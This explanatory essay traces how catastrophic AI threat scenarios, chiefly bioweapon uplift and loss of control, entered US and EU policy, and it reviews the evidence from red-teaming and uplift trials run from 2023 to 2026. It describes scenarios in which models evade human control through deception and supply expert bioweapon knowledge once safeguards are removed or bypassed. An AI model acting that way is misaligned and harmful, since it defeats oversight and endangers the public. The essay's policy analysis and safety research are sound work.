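# Who defines catastrophic AI scenarios, and how their framing shapes policy

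## What a threat scenario is and how it gets into policy

Governments began to write rules for the most capable AI models in 2023, and most of those rules are based on a short list of feared disasters: an AI model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, a model carries out or assists a crippling cyberattack, or people lose the ability to correct a model or switch it off. Some versions of the list also include large-scale manipulation or disinformation. Officials and researchers use these scenarios to decide which models to regulate, what developers must test, and when a government may step in.

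The lists are more alike than their origins would suggest. The Bletchley Declaration, which British officials prepared for a summit in November 2023, singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and problems of control. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 named weapons, cyber operations and the evasion of human control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. California's 2025 law on frontier models includes weapons, cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control.

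The lists may be similar because the evidence led everyone to the same conclusions, or because a fairly small group of people wrote them or advised those who did. Both could be true. The difference matters because a danger on the list brings tests, reporting duties and budgets, while discrimination, surveillance and job loss mostly fall under other laws or none.

### The working vocabulary

A threat scenario describes a chain of events by which AI leads to serious harm, and people use it to argue for a rule or a test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps such chains as causal pathways to harm, to find the points where a safeguard could break them. In the biological case, a person with bad intentions and little training asks a model for help. The model supplies know-how that the person could not have got elsewhere, and the person then obtains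 the materials, makes the agent and releases it. The model's contribution to this chain is called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the tools they had before. Even if a test finds a large uplift, the person may not be able to get the materials.

Framing is the choice of what counts as the problem, who causes it and which remedies fit. Different framings of the same scenario lead to quite different laws. For example, the remedy would apply to an AI model's developer if the problem is the information the model can provide, but to the companies that synthesise DNA if the problem is that anyone can order it by post.

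Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm.

There is no fixed threshold for calling an event "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization* gives several million deaths as an example. Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that researchers on global catastrophes tend to think of losses on the order of 10% of humanity. According to the Center for Data Innovation, US statutes on frontier models use mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. An event could therefore count as a catastrophe under California law and fall several orders of magnitude short of the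 threshold in the research literature.

### Where "frontier AI" came from

A white paper of July 2023 is the natural starting point for anyone tracing these lists. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could prove dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. (A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.) They gave four examples of such dangers:

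- letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception and obfuscation

The four risks in the later EU code match this list almost item for item.

Within months, people were disputing who had coined the term. Making Science Public (2023), a blog, recorded the exchange. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined it and that the British government had let industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors but mostly others, though he understood that the term was already in use. Some of the paper's co-authors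 later wrote in Lawfare that they had introduced it. Of the paper's 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and another four listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. This mix does not fit a simple account of either industry capture or independent scholarship. The paper also carried a notice that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in it.

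Anderljung and colleagues' definition covered models that *could* be dangerous, because they wanted safeguards in place before anyone had demonstrated the danger. They conceded that models at the time did not yet appear to have such capabilities. The definition left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. Yet their first evidence for the weapons danger came from a narrow system, a drug-discovery model that researchers had set to look for toxic molecules and that found over 40,000 candidates. Their other example, an agent built on a language model and connected to a remote-controlled laboratory, fits the definition better.

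They also admitted that the definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, as a first way to pick out candidates. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* left danger out of its definition, which covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of the day. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* records one definition that starts at 10^26 operations and another that starts at about 2 × 10^24, a fifty-fold difference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) returns to a definition based on capability, with no compute threshold. A poor proxy can seriously weaken a law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, when officials had to raise the threshold for a "high-performance computer" six times within a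 decade and still could not keep up with the hardware.

Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that the American frontier was a licence for land grabs and exploitation, and that the metaphor could excuse the same in AI. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, written from inside the field, compares six terms, from "frontier AI" to "superintelligence", by the setting in which each works best.

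### From a paper to a required test

A scenario usually starts in a research paper or in a company's test of its own model. Witnesses and campaigners then describe it to a wider public in testimony or open letters. Drafters define it in a policy text, and finally a regulator, or a code that companies sign, requires developers to evaluate their models for it. Some scenarios skip a stage, and many never lead to a required evaluation.

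A threat scenario changes on its way into policy, mostly by losing its qualifications. In their footnote on deception, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether models would develop in that direction, but that dismissing the possibility would be rash. An open letter is too short for such caveats. The 2023 warning from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, was a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not say how AI might cause it. A legal definition has to specify a mechanism again, but as a category that a model either falls into or does not. An evaluation narrows the scenario further, to a question that a laboratory can answer before a product launch. Harms that nobody knows how to test for in a laboratory seem likely to be dropped at this stage, however important they are.

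### How to tell whether a framing travelled

Similar lists do not prove a common source. Drafting records come closest to settling the matter. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, report that the Center for AI Safety co-drafted SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of advanced models, so in that case nobody needs to infer influence from resemblance. (The governor vetoed the bill, which is a reminder that writing a text and making law are different achievements.)

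Matching wording is nearly as good evidence when the words are unusual enough. Scholars who trace the descent of manuscripts look for shared mistakes, because two scribes will rarely make the same error independently. The word "cyberattack" appearing in two documents is therefore very weak evidence that one drew on the other. The phrase about evading human control through deception and obfuscation is strong evidence, since it recurs almost unchanged in the executive order three months after the July paper. So is Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, which, as Bareis and colleagues note, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. But a speech is not a rule, and the quotation by itself shows only that she or her staff had read the statement.

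People who work on both a research paper and a policy document have an opportunity to carry ideas from one to the other, but their involvement doesn't show that they did. Sara Hooker was a co-author of the July paper and also sat on the expert panel that reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. Irene Solaiman, whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for feedback, sat on the same panel. But the panel only commented on the discussion paper, and it included Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of AI hype. Bareis and colleagues make a similar point about Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of existential risk and was appointed to chair one of the working groups for the EU code. Only successive drafts or the participants' accounts could establish what he changed in the text. Dates can't establish that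 a policy drew on a particular source, though they can rule a source out.

If a worry predates its supposed source, or if people reached it from a different starting point, that is evidence that it arose independently. There are many examples of both. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines brought closer a catastrophe of machine dominance. States banned biological weapons in the 1970s, and an official who had spent a career on pathogens could wonder whether chatbots would help people misuse them without having read a white paper on the subject. So the presence of these dangers on a list is weak evidence that the drafters borrowed them. The order and wording of the dangers, and what the drafters left out, are more informative.

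### Who competes to define the danger

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the competitors into three groups and compare one manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity, represents the existential-risk camp. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study the harms AI already causes.

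| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | AI pursues its own goals and disempowers or kills everyone | Technology solves every material problem | Technology serves marginalised communities, who can refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first; the laboratories are not serious about it | Builders and markets lead; regulators obstruct | Communities share authorship, pay and power |
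| Science and technology | AI takes discovery out of human hands | The one lasting source of growth | Political, never neutral |
| Human agency | Doom, unless states agree on an "off switch" | Abundance, unless states interfere | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Their main finding, in the bottom row, is that all three texts present the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the writer's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the options that policymakers consider. That is plausible for manifestos, which are written to make claims like this, but one text per camp cannot show that the camps' policy staff think the same way. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find traces of these assumptions in government policy, but say they do not know whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the media or some other channel.

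Bareis and colleagues count Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance among those whose ties moved the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto, which treats warnings of existential risk as the enemy, so the labels need care.

Security officials and company staff also fall outside the scheme, though they arguably did more of the drafting than any manifesto writer. Security officials think in terms of adversaries, weapons and export licences, and they can take AI-assisted bioterrorism seriously without having any opinion about superintelligence. Kevin Wolf, who co-wrote the July paper, had run export administration at the US Commerce Department. Company staff build the models, run many of the tests and write the safety frameworks, so they have the best access to the evidence, but they also have a commercial interest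 in which evidence counts.

### The make-up of the field

An epistemic community is a network of experts with shared beliefs and methods whose advice policymakers rely on. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that AI safety is one, with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and the study of existential risk. They examine four places where its members form and spread their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find a job through the community's advisers, and then publish for readers on its forums. Grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped up this process in 2022, until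 his exchange collapsed. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues expect this spread to give them lasting influence.

They chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so their study does not show whether critics of AI recruit and reinforce one another in a similar way. The study appeared in a journal issue that had its own stance. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's view that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power".

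Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, and that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The 83% figure probably overstates the divide, because they sorted papers by keyword and 51% of the authors in the network had a record that mixed both vocabularies. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where, if Ahmed and colleagues are right, the safety field does much of its thinking.

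Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique as researchers at Oxford and Cambridge institutes devoted to these risks. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that humanity should develop into something posthuman, that the right act maximises total well-being, and that the far future outweighs the present. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's *potential*, so a billion years of stable, fair life without much new technology would count as one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will one day live. On that assumption, cutting extinction risk by one in a billion is worth 10^43 lives in expectation, which outweighs any harm to people alive today.

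Cremer and Kemp also argue that researchers looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone will favour speculative hazards over climate change, because nobody can yet rule out the speculative mechanisms, while data limit what researchers can claim about the climate. This argument applies directly to AI. They think funding matters too. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up with a Facebook co-founder's fortune, had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity, and had paid $55 million to establish a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the pair had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper, partly over fears that funders would turn away.

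The values of the community that studies extinction risk affect policy less than it may seem. Even Cremer and Kemp say that unrepresentative views may still be correct, and that nearly everyone agrees extinction is bad. A statute that defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage can be justified without a theory of posthuman potential. A defender could add that other moral outlooks dominate most of the world's institutions, so one community specialising in extinction does little harm. The criticism applies more strongly to how risks were selected, because only some dangers had well-funded experts ready with definitions when legislators asked for them in 2023.

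### What "AI safety" should cover

The dispute over what "AI safety" means is also about that selection. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether it concerns bias, privacy or bioterrorism. They show that many practitioners would accept this definition if asked, yet talk and act as if safety meant preventing catastrophes from future systems. Where the field's boundary is drawn helps determine who gets funding and whom legislators invite as experts.

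Their best argument is that present and catastrophic harms can share causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, and most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models that apply to both kinds of harm. A field that admits only catastrophic risk will overlook these connections, exclude people with relevant knowledge, and let developers talk about safety while resisting rules on present harms. They answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority by saying that work on these risks would lose only its *automatic* priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect it would not.

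The reply is weaker than it looks because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define their preferred scenario as one in which the community ranks projects solely by expected harm reduction, which almost guarantees that it comes out ahead. Real institutions would have to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against the certainty of biased hiring, and the argument has no common scale for comparing them.

The case for a narrow meaning is partly legal. The Center for Data Innovation points out that discrimination and surveillance depend on how people use a system, while a dangerous capability depends on how a developer builds it. It therefore argues that frontier laws should cover only exceptional risks and leave the rest to measures such as Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions. Anderljung and colleagues likewise described frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of measures and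 called for urgent action on current harms. Roytburg and Miller describe an engineering version, the scoping argument, which holds that testers can measure a specified capability, while a call for "justice" gives developers little to implement.

Critics answer that talent, money and political attention are limited, so a focus on unlikely disasters postpones justice for people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They decline to judge between the two arguments, and their co-authorship data could not settle the matter, because a gap between research communities does not show that one took resources from the other. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts long-term risks as a serious subject but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. The effect of a narrow frontier statute depends largely on whether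 other laws cover present harms. In a state that already regulates automated decisions, the statute takes nothing away from people whom an algorithm turns down for a job. If legislators pass the frontier statute and no other AI law, its narrow definition gives catastrophic risk priority without anyone having argued for that.

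## Biological weapons: from company tests to a US executive order

In the United States, the biological threat probably did more than any other scenario to make catastrophic risk a priority. In 2023, concern about it moved from a university classroom to a presidential order within five months, before anyone had published the full results of a controlled test of whether chatbots help would-be attackers more than a search engine does.

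### From a classroom to the Senate

The group of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave an early warning in June 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a course exercise in which students without scientific training tried to get chatbots to help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them, and suggested paying a contract laboratory for anyone without laboratory skills. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no training, as soon as somebody credibly identified such agents.

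One lesson is weak evidence for that conclusion. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise involved three groups of three or four students and had no comparison with the internet alone. It showed that the chatbots of early 2023 would answer such questions, but not whether the answers provided uplift.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running longer tests of its own. Its July 2023 post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming its model, or deliberately trying to draw harmful answers out of it. They used a private interface without the monitoring that protects the public product, and found that the model could sometimes supply detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge. The testers came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy,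 according to *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023). Anthropic declined to tell Matsakis more about the findings. In his *Written Statement* to a Senate forum in December 2023, Gryphon's head, Rocco Casagrande, said the firm had worked with developers of leading models since February.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the results to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July. He argued that the difficulty of some steps in making a biological weapon helps keep people safe. Fox News quotes him as saying that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large attacks.

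Amodei also sorted the dangers of AI by date. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he put bias in the short term and risks to humanity in the longer term, and told the senators that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". This framing was effective because it presented biological weapons as worse than bias and nearer than extinction. Reuters headlined its report on the hearing *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

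The senators had few ways to check these claims. Anthropic had briefed government officials but kept the details from the public because a full account of what the model got right would itself be dangerous. So the main evidence for the scenario was a company's confidential test of its own product, as described by its chief executive. Amodei had an interest in being believed, but it is less clear whether being believed would help or hurt his company, since he was telling Congress that products like his might soon help people commit mass murder.

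### The definition in the order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. ("Dual-use" is an older term for goods and research with both peaceful and harmful applications.) The order gave three examples of how a model could pose such a risk: by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws, and by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

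The evidence for these three was very uneven in October 2023. Criminals and governments already carried out cyberattacks every day, but it was unclear how much AI would add. The evidence for the biological example came from the MIT exercise, Anthropic's unpublished tests and the views of some specialists. The case for loss of control rested mostly on arguments about future systems. The definition treated all three equally, and a model that met any one of them qualified. It included every danger listed in Anderljung and colleagues' July paper except disinformation.

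The executive order also required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* points out that the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

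President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The order's phrases about CBRN weapons appear in later state and federal bills.

### Who helped to write it

RAND, a think tank with decades of defence work, helped to draft the order. The fullest public list of the connections is a 2024 letter to RAND from Ted Cruz, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the letter, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the rules on dual-use models.

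Cruz went further and wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in testimony to Congress on 19 September 2023. In a footnote, Cruz asks the reader to compare the testimony with the order, but he does not match any recommendation to a clause. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when, by Cruz's own account, RAND was helping with the text. The testimony may have reflected a draft of the order as easily as it inspired one.

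Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, according to a Politico figure cited by VentureBeat. VentureBeat also notes that Matheny sat on the trust that appoints part of Anthropic's board, and that he and Alstott had worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises another Politico report that Open Philanthropy paid for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing at which Amodei spoke. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The fellowships were legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay such salaries.

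Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, defended RAND to VentureBeat, saying that advising policymakers is "literally what we do" and that Politico's tone was conspiratorial. He said his centre had not been directly involved in the order, though its work might have indirectly influenced parts of it. He also pointed out that the provisions on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) had appeared months earlier in voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House. He added that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI security, so anyone with much experience of the subject was likely to have met them.

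This is a fair defence of the individuals, but it also concedes much of the critics' argument. When the White House wanted people who had already thought about AI and pandemics, it had few to choose from, and one foundation had funded many of them. That doesn't mean the foundation chose what went into the order. Even the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

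Both the letter and the Examiner article have a political purpose. Cruz wrote less than eight weeks before a presidential election, and spends much of the letter accusing the administration of censorship and of using AI rules to spy on Americans. He wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, and describes Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, obtained its documents through a records request. They show that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank established with Open Philanthropy's money. But that was in 2021 and 2022, before the order, and the article focuses on export controls on chips. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and had answered only to the president and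 senior staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring law. The documents are good evidence of who worked where and who paid them, but they do little to explain the order's contents.

### The specialists who doubted it

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Matsakis that each stage of such a programme needs different, highly trained people, including specialists in the exact pathogen. A model might eventually do some of their work, but in her view it could not replace the practical wisdom that people gain in a laboratory, which scholars call tacit knowledge. This knowledge matters especially in biology because the raw material is alive and fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that nobody can reliably predict how a new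 pathogen will behave once it is among people.

Matsakis noticed that the AI researchers who warned of biological attack rarely mentioned these arguments. An anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, had checked the citations in one policy paper on the subject and found the evidence unconvincing. Hyperdimensional similarly complains that the references in a Centre for the Governance of AI paper on open-source models tend to lead to other papers that assert the danger without evidence. Such a chain of citations can make a conjecture look well established, and a busy official would have no reason to trace it to the end.

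There were biologists on both sides of the dispute. Casagrande's team were biologists, and he told Matsakis that the models were far more capable at science than he had expected. Unlike the doubters, who relied on decades of evidence about weapons programmes, he had spent months with the models in private, and AI companies were paying his firm. In the order, officials sided with the specialists who had tested the models. That choice was defensible given the evidence available to them, but nobody had yet measured the doubters' central point, although it could be measured.

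*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, has since answered the tacit-knowledge argument in detail. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, which teenagers pick up for student competitions. If they are right, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence applies better to ambitious state programmes than to a crude attack.

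Another doubt is whether many people want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. A lack of skill is evidently not the only thing preventing such attacks. This record is consistent with Amodei's fear, which concerns people who already want to kill but lack the expertise. Testing models cannot show how many such people exist.

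The doubters also wanted a different remedy. Hyperdimensional argued that governments should control the physical steps rather than police software, above all by making DNA synthesis companies check what they sell and to whom. The order also promoted such checks, by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. Trump's revocation removed that rule before it took effect. He issued a replacement that would have reached further, but the deadline for its details passed without any. When two senators introduced a bill to require screening in early 2026, screening was not compulsory for anyone in the United States, although both sides of the argument supported it. Companies were still testing their models, a practice the two sides disputed.

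### The first controlled studies, 2024

The missing measurements began to appear three months after the order. In the basic design, one group plans an attack with a chatbot and the internet, another uses the internet alone, and experts grade the plans, which no one carries out. Peppin and colleagues collected the details of these studies.

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Result |
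|---|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | "Potential for uplift" |
| RAND, January 2024 | 45, with varied expertise in biology and language models | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

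Soon after the order, RAND published a study showing that chatbots made no detectable difference, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had promoted the scenario to please its funders. The study compared only about 15 plans, because participants wrote them in small teams, and it used models from the summer of 2023. OpenAI tested more people and found slightly more accurate answers with GPT-4, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both studies were better at ruling out an enormous effect than a moderate one.

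Gryphon took part in all three of the studies that had a comparison group, including RAND's, as Peppin and colleagues point out. The consultancy had also red-teamed Claude before Amodei's testimony and advised the Senate forum. It then helped to produce most of the public evidence on whether the testimony was right. Two of the three studies had null results, which is some reassurance about Gryphon's independence, but one consultancy's expertise is still a narrow base for a national policy.

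Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support the popular fears. They asked researchers to study the whole chain from intention to release, and to pay more attention to specialised biological models than to general chatbots. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, companies that build language models and would bear the cost of any compulsory test. But the last-named author, Sara Hooker, had also co-written Anderljung and colleagues' July 2023 paper, so the sceptics and the drafters overlapped. The review was a sound reading of the evidence published by then, but the models it covered are now several generations old.

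### 2025: when a company could not rule it out

Anthropic ran a new trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon the year before, graded the plans. The group with Claude scored 2.53 times as high, according to a table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

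Partly on this evidence, Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. In its *System card* (2025), the company said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the danger threshold.

The wording marks a change in the burden of proof. In 2024, researchers who found no significant difference reported no evidence of uplift, and readers took that as reassurance. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a company that fails to show that a model is safe has to treat it as dangerous. With eight to ten people in a group, the choice of rule nearly decides the outcome, because a sample that small will seldom prove or exclude an effect. There is a good case for the stricter rule when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it means that the 2025 safeguards are not, by themselves, evidence that the 2023 forecast had come true.

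Other companies moved toward similar assessments. Transformer reports that by December 2025, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index lists no human trial like Anthropic's for any of the six other developers it covers.

### Two studies in February 2026

Two much larger studies appeared in the same month and seemed to contradict each other. The first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory. It randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that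 stand in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only 5.2% of participants with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through the procedures, with a higher share of people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

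The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

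The published error range for the 4.16 figure, 2.63 to 6.87, applies to an odds ratio, which runs higher than a plain ratio of success rates. The novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, so they still got most of the problems wrong.

This largely explains how both studies can be right. Making something in a laboratory takes many steps, most of which have to go well, whereas answering a question takes only one. If a procedure needed three independent right answers in a row, people who are right 5% of the time would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts, and people who are right 17% of the time about once in 200. The second group would be roughly forty times as likely to succeed, but in a trial with 77 people in each group, the most likely result is that nobody in either group would. Real laboratory work allows retries and is more forgiving than this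 example, but a large improvement in knowledge can still go undetected when the final goal is hard enough.

The laboratory trial was also less conclusive than its headline. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their main result is compatible both with AI more than doubling completions and with AI cutting them by three quarters. It does rule out, with some confidence, that the chatbots of mid-2025 turned most beginners into competent virologists.

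An exception in the computer study supports the same conclusion. On one long virology problem, people with AI did no better than people without it, which Zhang and colleagues think is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. The uplift may therefore come largely from help with finding and digesting information, and shrink when people already have the information they need. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) draws on a wider set of studies and similarly concludes that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks.

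The division between digital and physical tasks is less clear in the laboratory records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which included a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 had then succeeded at the bench, so most of the failures appeared to be in the physical work. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who got as far as choosing had used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method, often on a chatbot's advice. Only 29 people had been in a position to succeed, and 12 of them (41%) did, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding.

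So part of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find more uplift. They work for SecureBio and RAND, and SecureBio staff also co-wrote the computer study, so the interpretation comes from one side of the debate. The count of which participants used what is harder to dispute. Only another laboratory trial can show whether better advice would have helped many more people finish.

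### Later results, and the forecast of 2023

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published the most carefully specified planning study in July 2026. They defined in advance who counted as a non-expert, what kinds of attack the plans had to cover (those meant to cause at least 100 casualties) and how large a difference would count as material. Some participants planned with a model from the start, others planned without one, and a third group planned alone and then revised with a model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. The study confirmed material uplift in one of the four CBRN domains, radiological weapons. It did not confirm material uplift for biological weapons, the danger with its own threshold in the executive order.

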